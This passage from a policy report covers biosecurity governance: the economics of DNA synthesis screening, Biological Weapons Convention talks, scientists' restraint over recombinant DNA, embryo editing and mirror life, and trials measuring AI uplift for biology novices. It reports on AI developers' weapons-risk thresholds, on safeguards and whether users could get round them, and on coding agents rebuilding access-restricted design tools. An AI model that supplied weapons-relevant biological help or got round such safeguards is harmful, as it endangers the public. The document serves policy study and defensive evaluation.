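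The estimate of how far American rules would reach is weaker than the argument. Mehta and Hopkins think these rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. They take the American share of purchases, 30 to 40 per cent, from a market-research company. To support the estimate of one half, they cite an expert's view that about 75 per cent of American life-science research receives federal money, but this does not show how many orders from other countries a foreign supplier would screen.

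A supplier's incentives depend on what the rule covers. Suppose Cedar, a foreign company, sells 10,000 genes a year, 3,500 of them to Americans. Like the hypothetical supplier Birch, it spends $90 to make a gene and charges $100, and screening would add $6 to the cost of each order. Because every company selling to Americans has to screen, Cedar can charge its American customers $106. Its other customers can still buy unscreened DNA from a competitor for $100, so Cedar cannot raise its price for them.

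| What Cedar does | Profit from American orders | Profit from other orders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screens only American orders | $35,000 | $65,000 | $100,000 |
| Screens every order | $35,000 | $26,000 | $61,000 |
| Leaves the American market | $0 | $65,000 | $65,000 |

If the law covers only sales to Americans, Cedar will screen those and leave its other 6,500 orders unchecked. If the law makes Cedar screen all its orders worldwide, Cedar earns slightly more by giving up its American customers. At these prices, a supplier would keep selling to Americans only if they placed more than 37.5 per cent of its orders.

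Extending screening may cost real suppliers less than it costs Cedar. Most of the cost may be for software and trained staff, which a company needs even if it screens only its American orders. Screening the rest would then cost little more, and a single procedure might be simpler to run. Both points would strengthen the market argument.

None of this affects a supplier that sells only outside the United States. If Oak, a second hypothetical company, has no American customers and its own country has no screening law, it gains nothing by following American rules. It might win some of Cedar's customers if Cedar raised its prices for everyone. A person planning harm would not need to get past Cedar's screening if Oak were willing to ship to them. The African researchers who reported little screening may be buying from companies like Oak, though the interviews do not show where those companies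 sell.

Trade restrictions could also reduce the United States' influence over the suppliers it most needs to reach. Many companies that make gene-length DNA are Chinese, and earlier drafts of the BIOSECURE Act, the American procurement ban on certain biotechnology firms, named BGI. A company that loses its federally funded customers under such a ban has one less reason to follow American screening rules. The US government would have to decide whether keeping a Chinese supplier out of its market matters more than being able to set conditions for its entry.

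The best prospect is for several large markets to adopt similar rules. Because the proposed European law includes exports, it would cover some sales that American law could not. If other countries did the same, fewer companies could stay in business without screening. New Zealand has a bill that would require screening, and Mehta and Hopkins attribute the bill partly to informal contacts between officials there and abroad. But it has stalled over disputed provisions on genetically modified organisms, which are unrelated to screening.

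### Scientific advice and money for the convention

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 2022 to work towards a scientific advisory body and a body to support peaceful cooperation. As of 2026, they are still negotiating the terms.

The scientific body would review new developments and tell the parties how these affect the treaty. Its experts would serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They could set up a temporary working group on a subject such as benchtop synthesizers. Delegates accepted this provision in August 2026, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also notes progress on annual reports to the parties, which would be a large improvement on waiting for the treaty's review conference, held every five years.

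Delegates still disagree about how independent the experts should be. Under one draft, the review conference would have to choose the body's broad themes by consensus, so a single government could block an awkward subject. Some delegates wanted to remove that condition, but the BioWeapons Prevention Project reports that others wanted to keep it. Experts would have to declare conflicts of interest, but delegates had not decided what should happen to those who did not. Even a fully independent body could only give advice, which governments could ignore.

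The cooperation fund would offer help as an incentive. For example, a government that lacked trained laboratory inspectors could ask for a course or equipment. A small steering group would oversee the programme. The Working Group's 2025 draft also proposed an international laboratory network, shared teaching materials and fellowships for scientists. These could help countries carry out their existing treaty duties, but the plan has no penalty for countries that take the help and neglect those duties.

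The fund has no assured income. India reminded delegates in August that the fund was originally meant to rely on compulsory contributions from every party, but negotiators made them voluntary as a compromise. The Netherlands said it was unlikely to contribute on its own if the EU could not, so the American objection to money from non-parties could deprive the fund of more than one donor.

The group's chair, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, has warned that if the 2027 review conference only starts a new process, the parties might have to wait until the next conference, in 2032, to put the results into effect. He wants the final report to identify measures that the 2027 conference can introduce immediately.

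### Could AI check compliance?

President Trump proposed a different approach in September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He did not say what information the system would use, who would run it or what would happen when it found something suspicious. CBW Events' account of the first two days of the August 2026 session mentions no American proposal for such a system.

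Such a system could help analysts combine information that is now scattered, for example by comparing a country's yearly reports to the convention with satellite images and with its equipment purchases and scientific papers. If a vaccine institute bought far more growth medium than it needed, the kind of clue UN inspectors found in Iraq, the software could detect it sooner than a person could.

Suppose 10,000 laboratories have equipment that could be used for weapons and five are misusing it. Software that flags 90 per cent of the guilty laboratories and 2 per cent of the innocent ones would flag an average of 4.5 guilty laboratories and about 200 innocent ones. Somebody would have to visit the flagged laboratories or obtain their records to find out which were guilty, and the convention gives nobody the right to do either. A government that wanted to cheat could also leave its weapons work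 out of the data, as the Soviet Union did in its yearly reports.

States would also have to trust the software. If it were shared and used only public data, Russian, Chinese and American analysts could rerun the analysis and argue about the result. But much of the best evidence of a secret programme comes from intelligence agencies, which are reluctant to reveal their sources. The system would miss more if it left this evidence out, but including it would require other governments to accept findings they could not check.

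### A new agency or treaty

Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, proposed an International Agency for Biological Safety in 2020, but governments have not created it. The agency would be based on the Biological Weapons Convention and accountable to the UN Security Council. It could have the inspectors and technical staff that the convention lacks, but the Council's permanent members could veto action on its most serious cases.

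Money is probably a smaller obstacle than disagreement over what inspectors could do. An agency with the same budget as the chemical weapons organisation, about €80 million a year, would cost the convention's 189 parties an average of about €420,000 each, with wealthier countries presumably paying much more and poorer ones much less. More funding would not resolve the dispute over trade secrets and defence laboratories that ended the verification talks in 2001.

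Patrick and Barton put more weight on strengthening existing arrangements. They would give the convention more staff, improve its verification, expand the UN's power to investigate violations, and have like-minded governments impose penalties together. A smaller group can act without waiting for every country to agree, as the Australia Group does on export controls. Its members can refuse to trade with countries outside the group, though they cannot bind them.

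A treaty limited to DNA screening would need fewer members to be useful. According to the Institute for Progress report on the DNA supply chain, 69 per cent of the companies that make gene-length DNA are in China, the United States and the European Union. An agreement among the three could cover most of these companies, if each government enforced it. Such a treaty would be easier to verify than a ban on weapons, because inspectors could place test orders without entering a military laboratory. It would still miss benchtop machines unless it also covered the companies that make them, and it would give suppliers a reason to move to countries outside the agreement.

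### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Coverage | Enforcement | Speed of revision | Benefit to poorer states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHO framework | All life-science research, where governments choose to use it | None | Moderate; needs no treaty change | Free guidance, but no money |
| Tianjin guidelines | Scientists whose institutions adopt them | Left to employers and funders | Slow, but the principles are general | Small |
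| IBBIS software | Suppliers that choose it | None | Fast | Large for small suppliers, since it is free |
| ISO 20688-2 | Suppliers of longer DNA that choose it or need it for a sale | Audits and loss of customers | Slow; ISO normally reviews standards every five years | Mixed: easier exports, but certification costs money |
| Scientific advisory body | All parties to the convention | None; advice only | Fast if it reports every year | Some, if experts come from all regions |
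| Cooperation fund | Parties that ask for help | None | Moderate; depends on donors and the steering group | Potentially large |
| AI-assisted verification | Undecided | Undecided | Software could change quickly; agreed powers could not | Unclear |
| New agency or broad treaty | Countries that join | Potentially strong | Slow | Depends on the terms |
| Market-access rule | Suppliers that want the market's customers | Strong for covered sales | Fast if a regulator can amend it | Small unless free tools and help come with it |

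The most promising combination is binding rules in several large markets, a shared standard to keep them compatible, and free software for small suppliers. Each part compensates for a weakness in another. For example, the rules supply the incentive that IBBIS lacks, and the software reduces the cost that might drive a company like Cedar away. The combination could begin without an agreement in Geneva, but it would do little about secret government weapons programmes, which do not need to buy DNA from a commercial supplier.

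### Who bears the cost of security?

Many developing countries object that rich states cite security to limit their access to technology. The dispute over export licences under the Biological Weapons Convention is the oldest example. Countries outside the Australia Group have no vote on which equipment needs a licence. In August 2026 India asked that any verification system be "equal and non-discriminatory" for all parties.

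DNA screening could exclude people even if nobody intended it to. Suppose a new laboratory in Malawi orders a gene from a dangerous bacterium to develop a cheap diagnostic test. The laboratory has published little, its staff use personal email addresses, and the supplier has never heard of it. A well-known European university would pass the customer check easily, but the Malawian laboratory would have to send more documents and wait. The supplier might earn only $10 from the order and could face a fine for a mistake, so it may refuse.

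Supporters of screening reply that suppliers assess each order and customer, whereas an export control may apply to a whole country. Most orders contain no sequence of concern, so a laboratory in any country can usually buy what it needs. This reply is convincing for routine research, but less so for scientists who study local diseases, because their work is more likely to involve listed pathogens. Suppliers could reduce the harm by accepting a letter from a health ministry or national academy in place of a publication record, explaining refusals, and letting customers request a second review.

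Another reply is that an epidemic would do particular harm in countries with few hospitals and little money for vaccines. That gives poorer countries a strong interest in preventing one, but it doesn't mean they should pay as much as richer countries. Screening benefits everyone, including people in countries that contribute nothing, so wealthy governments would gain from paying for software and training abroad.

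Governments that oppose export controls do not necessarily oppose screening. Zakaria and colleagues found that in many regions outside the United States, Europe and New Zealand, governments have barely discussed screening, so it is not in dispute. They may be willing to adopt it if they help write the rules and receive support to carry them out, but they have more reason to resist if they first encounter it as a condition that foreigners have imposed on their laboratories.

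A dispute over access has delayed the WHO's pandemic agreement. Countries that provide samples of dangerous pathogens want a fair share of the vaccines and treatments that companies develop from them. WHO members adopted the agreement in May 2025 but postponed the detailed rules on this exchange, and countries cannot sign it until those rules are settled. WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026) shows that members were still negotiating the rules in September 2026. Delegates to the Biological Weapons Convention have tried to avoid a similar split by writing matching texts for the scientific body and the cooperation fund, so that neither side has to accept the other's priority first.

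## Can scientists agree in advance not to build something?

Governments have spent years negotiating international rules for biology, and scientists have sometimes moved faster by agreeing among themselves not to do certain experiments. They have tried this with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, with changes to human embryos that later generations would inherit, and with mirror organisms, which nobody has yet made.

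### Recombinant DNA: a pause with an end in sight

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues asked what would happen if the bacterium escaped. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria.

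The letter had no legal force, but no laboratory is known to have broken the pause. The pause required little of scientists, who could continue most of their research and knew that an international meeting would soon reconsider the question.

About 140 people attended that meeting, at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They replaced the pause with graded containment, a system that matched precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Physical precautions ranged from ordinary good practice at the bench to sealed rooms with filtered air. Biological precautions included using a weakened strain of bacteria that would probably die outside the laboratory.

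The NIH turned this idea into guidelines in June 1976. A scientist copying a gene from a harmless relative of *E. coli* could work at an ordinary bench. One copying primate DNA, which might contain hidden viruses able to infect people, needed either the most secure laboratory or a slightly less secure one with an especially weak strain of bacteria. The guidelines prohibited a few experiments, including copying the genes for potent toxins. As scientists gained experience and saw no signs of the feared hazards, the NIH relaxed the rules, and by the early 1980s it had exempted most experiments.

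The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, though companies generally said they would follow them. Even grant holders did not always comply. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, admitted that it had copied the rat insulin gene using carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The group said it had destroyed the material, and it repeated the work with an approved carrier.

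Scientists often cite Asilomar as a model of self-government. The historian Luis Campos, interviewed in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026), disagrees. He calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human" and says the participants did not start writing guidelines until lawyers raised the question of liability. They also said little about the people an accident might affect. Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon had a say through their city council, which in the summer of 1976 halted some of the work planned at Harvard and the following February passed a local law that also covered private companies.

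The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar meeting also kept biological weapons off the agenda. Graded containment protects against accidents, but it does little to stop a laboratory from deliberately making a more dangerous organism. The Soviet Union was then setting up a secret programme that would apply genetic engineering to weapons, and Soviet scientists attended the meeting.

A fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 took up both omissions by including ethicists, social scientists and security specialists, and by putting pathogen research and biological weapons on the programme. Participants drafted short appeals, which they called entreaties, for others to endorse, rather than another common set of rules. One was a call for the world to prevent the creation of mirror life.

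### Genome editing: an agreement that one scientist broke

By 2015 a cheap and fairly precise tool called CRISPR had made it plausible to edit the genes of a human embryo. Most gene therapies alter only the patient, but a person whose genes were edited as an embryo can pass the changes to their children, who cannot consent to them. In March 2015 two groups of scientists, one of which included Berg, called for restraint. That December an international summit in Washington concluded that it would be "irresponsible" to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed, but that laboratory research could continue.

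Few patients lost anything by this, since most couples who carry an inherited disease can have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. But the agreement was looser than the 1974 pause, because it had no end date and nobody was responsible for deciding when its conditions had been met. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies said that clinical trials might one day be acceptable for serious diseases, under strict oversight.

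In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year. The edits had little medical justification, because doctors could already safely prevent an infected father from passing on the virus. Several American scientists had known about the plan, and some had advised him against it, but none made it public. The agreement had no procedure for reporting a colleague, and it was unclear whom they should have told.

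Chinese guidelines from 2003 already prohibited what He Jiankui did, but they set no penalties. A court convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him to three years in prison. China then changed its criminal law, and since March 2021 anyone who implants an edited embryo can be imprisoned for up to seven years. In the United States, Congress has used annual spending laws since late 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials that involve implanting edited embryos. A 2020 survey led by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited heritable editing, five of them with exceptions.

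He Jiankui's announcement did not start a rush to create gene-edited babies. In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, said he wanted to edit embryos too, but Russia's health ministry called the idea premature. That March, a group including two of CRISPR's pioneers called for a formal, fixed-term global moratorium, after which each country would decide for itself, but governments did not adopt one. Commercial interest has since grown. In late 2025 an American start-up called Preventive announced about $30 million for research on embryo editing, though it said it would not go ahead unless the method proved safe.

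### Mirror organisms: the warning

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Cells almost always use the same form of each. Their DNA is right-handed, and their proteins are made from left-handed amino acids. A mirror organism would use the opposite form of all these molecules. It could not evolve from existing life, so someone would have to build it.

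Until recently, biologists regarded building mirror bacteria as an attractive goal. In February 2019, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the National Science Foundation, and they chose this one. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Ornes that everybody thought the idea was "cool", and that nobody in the room specialised in immunology or infectious disease. The foundation awarded an initial grant that year, and Chinese and German public funders also supported mirror biology.

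Kevin Esvelt, whose biosecurity research had funding from the charity Open Philanthropy, began to suspect that nobody had properly examined the danger of mirror cells. In February 2022 he took his concerns to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman could not reassure him, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists Relman consulted. Over the next two years a growing group tried to disprove the claim that mirror cells would be catastrophic. The group briefed several governments, then published its findings in *Science* in December 2024 with a 299-page technical report.

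Some of the 38 signatories had once hoped to make mirror bacteria, including Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argued that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules and might respond too weakly to reversed molecules. Viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many other predators might be unable to eat them. A hardy strain could therefore spread like an invasive species while infecting people, animals and plants. The group called its analysis "necessarily uncertain" but could not rule out this outcome.

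The scientists thought safeguards would not solve the problem. A strain designed to die outside the laboratory might become able to survive there, or another group might copy the method and leave the safeguard out. New antibiotics could protect some patients, but nobody could treat every forest and field. The benefits also looked small. Mirror molecules may be useful as long-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell.

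The *Science* group concluded that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This is a preventive position on Paarlberg's scale, whereas Asilomar's participants had mostly asked how to do an experiment safely. The group asked funders to refuse to support work aimed at mirror bacteria. It also wanted to prevent anyone from producing a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and to consider monitoring sales of mirror DNA and its components. It recommended no new limits on research into individual mirror molecules.

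### How strong are the doubts?

Critics dispute both the danger and the timing. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (2026) that short mirror proteins have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also expects several common antibiotics to work on mirror bacteria. Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin argued in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would survive poorly and compete poorly with natural bacteria.

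These objections are reasons to think a catastrophe is less likely, but they don't rule it out. WHO agrees in *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that a few existing antibiotics should work, though the bacteria might become resistant, and drugs for people would not protect wildlife. Researchers can test some of the disputed claims by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, offers grants for such work. But researchers would have to make a whole mirror bacterium to observe how it behaves.

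Ting Zhu (2025), a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, thinks the alarm has come too early. His group needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 units, the longest so far. Biologists have not yet built even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its separate parts. In *Nature*, he compared restricting basic research now to banning alternating current long before anyone had wired a city. The *Science* group also thinks mirror life is at least a decade away, but it regards that time as a chance to act.

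### Where to stop

Nearly everyone in this debate opposes building a mirror organism that could endanger health or the environment, but they disagree about how far short of one to stop. The main dispute is over the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the structure that makes a cell's proteins. Zhu's group has been trying to build a simplified one since 2016, because it could make mirror drugs much faster than chemistry can. Adamala would stop before building a mirror ribosome, because she thinks a mirror cell would be fairly straightforward to make afterwards.

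Zhu proposes a later checkpoint, with binding rules written once someone has assembled an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. He argues that a mirror version would be so much harder to build that governments would still have time. The plan depends on that interval being long and on governments using it. Mirror chemistry would keep improving in the meantime, so the remaining step might be smaller by then than it looks today. The RAND study *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) also predicts few reliable warning signs.

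In Issues in Science and Technology's *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a RAND scientist argues for drawing the line earlier, leaving a gap so wide that a malicious group could not cross it unless legitimate laboratories had already done most of the work. He accepts that this might mean giving up useful science. Zhu's group would lose a decade of effort, so Zhu is partly objecting to his own loss. That doesn't make him wrong, but the former enthusiasts who signed the warning were arguing against their own research interests, which makes their change of mind more persuasive.

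### What the campaign has achieved

Scientists discussed the warning at meetings in Paris, Manchester and elsewhere during 2025. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a workshop requested by the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit set up after the warning. Another conference took place in Singapore in September 2026, according to *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language report from kz24.news.

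UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has said it will not fund research leading to their creation. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international safeguards well before mirror life becomes possible. None of these steps binds a laboratory with other funding.

The strongest rule so far is the U.S. Government policy of July 2026, which lists the creation of mirror organisms among the outcomes for which researchers may not use federal funds. The policy does not mention mirror ribosomes, so a grant reviewer would have to decide whether building one carries a "substantial risk" of leading to a mirror organism. Adamala and Zhu disagree on that question.

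### Why restraint came early, and whether it will last

| | Recombinant DNA | Heritable genome editing | Mirror organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who called for restraint | Eleven scientists at American institutions | Two groups of scientists, then an international summit | 38 scientists working in nine countries |
| What they gave up | Two kinds of experiment, for a limited time | Pregnancies from edited embryos | A long-term research goal |
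| How long it held | About seven months, until Asilomar | Less than four years | Since December 2024, so far as anyone knows |
| Who could defect | Any well-equipped molecular biology laboratory | A scientist working with a fertility clinic | Probably nobody yet; later a company, a state or a well-funded group |
| What replaced it | Graded containment and federal guidelines | National laws, some with prison terms | Nothing yet; funders' refusals and the American funding ban support it |

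Mirror organisms are an unusually easy case for early restraint. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts them with nuclear weapons, which already existed when experts warned about them and gave their owners a strategic advantage. Mirror bacteria do not exist and seem to have few uses. Few groups have the skills to try making them, and no company depends on selling them. The flu researchers who paused their H5N1 work in 2012 had more to lose, because they had already done the experiments and wanted to continue them.

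For the same reasons, the agreement has hardly been tested. According to BBC Science Focus, no group is known to be trying to make a mirror organism now, but nobody could succeed today anyway. The closest thing to a test is the mirror ribosome, which has a practical use and which scientists have not agreed to stop pursuing. Zhu never agreed to stop, so he has not broken any promise. But his case suggests that the consensus against making a mirror organism, which few people still want to do, is much firmer than the consensus against the useful steps towards it.

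The temptation to build mirror life will grow if the work becomes cheaper. In Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*, Glass imagines a drug company promising to build it safely and keep it contained. Kalra and colleagues expect that a defector might reject the warning, believe the risk is controllable, or want a weapon. He Jiankui was closest to the defector who believes the risk is controllable. He knew most of his colleagues objected, and he went ahead because he trusted his own judgement.

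He Jiankui's decision to break with the agreement on editing human embryos directly affected three children, and governments could respond with new laws. The rule-breaking over recombinant DNA did no known harm. If the warning about mirror bacteria is even roughly right, creating them once could be irreversible, so the agreement not to build them has to hold better than either of the earlier ones did.

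Kalra and colleagues therefore want the United States to promise never to build a mirror organism, even if it suspects that another country is trying. A second mirror organism would not protect Americans from the first. Kalra and colleagues also recommend open scientific work with China, and the *Science* group wanted any research on defences to be international. If officials list China as a country of concern, the American ban on funding research in such countries could obstruct both, because it would cover even harmless tests of how the immune system responds to mirror molecules.

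## How does AI change the oversight of biology?

Scientists could agree early not to build mirror organisms partly because few groups had the skills to try. Much of biosecurity depends on the same shortage of skills. Grant conditions and review committees cover trained people who work in institutions, and governments have worried less about everyone else because most people could not do the work. Researchers disagree about how much AI has changed who can do it.

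### Advice and design

General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can explain a laboratory method, help plan an experiment and suggest why it failed. This weakens the informal protection that comes from people lacking these skills. If a model could replace years of training, a person with no employer or grant could attempt work that now requires an institution, and rules enforced through employers and funders would not apply to them.

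Biological design tools are specialised models that learn from biological data and propose new proteins or genomes. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, researchers from Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such tools to design complete genomes, 16 of which became working viruses that infect bacteria. Design tools make controls that rely on lists of known hazards, including the screening of DNA orders, less reliable because a new design may resemble nothing on the list. The tools probably help skilled people most, since someone still has to make and test the designs.

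Language models can now operate design tools. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes coding agents, which write, run and correct software while the researcher gives only general directions. Some companies restrict public access to agents that use biological tools.

### The laboratory trial

Uplift is how much using an AI system increases a person's ability to complete a task. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of uplift. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants received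 no training in techniques beyond safety. They attempted five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

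The interval is too wide to rule out an effect from AI. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group to finish, but so few did that the trial lost much of its power to detect an effect. They calculated that it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

The trial gives some evidence of the absolute level of danger. Four of 77 people succeeded, and a standard calculation puts the true completion rate for such novices between about 1 and 13 per cent. Mid-2025 models did not make most beginners competent in eight weeks, even though the researchers had the software that normally blocks dangerous requests turned off.

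Other results favoured AI. At keeping human cells alive and growing, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers combined all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the low completion rates became clear, so it is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

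The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants did not have to find a laboratory, obtain materials or join the separate steps together, but harder in others, because they could not study at home or ask anyone for help. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, was one of the funders and had a representative on the trial's advisory board, but it had no authority over the design.

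### Why tests on a computer give a different answer

Novices gain far more from AI when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts without AI on three of the four problem sets that experts had attempted. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could provide.

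Researchers had seen a similar gap before the laboratory trial began. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire by doing a task and watching others do it. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera compares biology to plumbing or surgery. She argues that instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, so AI adds little if the difficulty lies in carrying them out. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) answer that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard.

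The trial partly supports each of them. Very few participants finished the core tasks, but more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to be hard without a mentor. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, so people can evidently learn some hands-on skills from videos.

Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice, which better models could correct. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one of the core tasks. The original paper counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen suitable materials. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the bench was therefore as high as 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent on the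 original count. The 29 may have been unusually careful, so the others might not have done as well with correct advice.

The same team, from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to badly worded questions. That is a good reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, but the study did not measure uplift from these models because no novice in it used one. No comparable laboratory trial with newer models appears to have been published.

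Automation may also reduce the need for skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments with DNA. People still built and supplied the laboratory and fixed some of its failures, and Turner notes that its makers have not shown that a novice could do dangerous work there.

Danger would rise more slowly than uplift, because an attacker also needs a motive, money and materials. Forecasters surveyed for Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

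### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

AI companies decide for themselves when a model needs stronger protection. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google added safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. These safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and running separate software that blocks such requests.

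Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's policy, describes CB-1 as the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons.

Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5, one of its strongest models, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic later classified Claude Opus 5 the same way.

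Anthropic has also reworded the higher threshold, CB-2. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to focus on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. A model now reaches it only if it could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but replacing a leading specialist is harder than assisting a team, so a model that met the old threshold might not meet the new one.

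Outsiders have examined some of these judgements. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on a later model, Mythos 5.1, and found that Anthropic's conclusion rested mostly on tests with human experts, possibly fewer than ten. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. So few people cannot settle a question on which the company itself is unsure, though its conclusion may still be right. SecureBio tested OpenAI models before release and remained concerned that they could help experts plan sophisticated misuse. It had not systematically checked whether a determined user could get around the safeguards.

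Some developers have not published evidence of this kind. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and listed such a trial only for Anthropic, which had used groups of eight to ten people.

### What governments regulate

The main distinction in the U.S. Government policy of July 2026 is between designing an organism and making it. The funding agency would check any proposal from the virologist in the earlier example against the policy. But the policy would not stop her from using federal money to design a new virus on a computer, unless an entity of concern took part. If she then asked for money to make the virus, and it might be dangerous, her proposal would go to the national board or fall under the ban.

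That line is reasonable because a computer file cannot infect anyone, and a ban on modelling would stop a great deal of harmless research. But files can be copied, and if the virologist published her design, someone with private money could make it without being subject to the policy. Under the policy, universities are to avoid releasing information that would compromise national security, but they judge for themselves what that covers.

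The policy sets no deadline for a first report from the White House group that will monitor AI in biology, and gives the group no power to restrict anything. Officials need to review the policy only once every four years, but Rodriguez and colleagues found important changes in the models after about one year. The administration is also promoting the technology it plans to monitor. Nextgov notes that biotechnology is a priority of the administration's Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025 to speed up research with AI.

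Britain has put money into using AI for biological defence. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* carries the government's announcement of a new non-profit with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies will contribute computing, model credits, access and technical support, so the value of their share depends partly on the prices they charge. The lab will first work on detecting outbreaks earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster.

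### Limiting the data

Some researchers would restrict the data used to train design tools. They would keep nearly all biological data open but put a small part, such as measurements of what makes a virus spread more easily, in secure systems that only approved scientists could use. A few developers have already limited their own training data. The developers of Evo 2, one of the tools in the Stanford and Arc work, left out viruses that infect people, animals and plants.

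The usual alternative is to control access to the finished tool and keep its code private. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a study from Britain's AI Security Institute and SecureBio, tested how well that protects the tool. The researchers gave coding agents a tool's training data and either the summary or the full text of the paper describing it. The agents had one graphics processor, 12 hours and no internet access.

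| Tool | Code already public? | Result with the full paper |
|---|---|---|
| A molecular design tool | No | All four agents averaged 99 to 101 per cent of the original's score |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs proteins to fit a given shape | Yes | Averages from 77 to 110 per cent |
| RFdiffusion3, which generates protein structures | Yes | No clear success |

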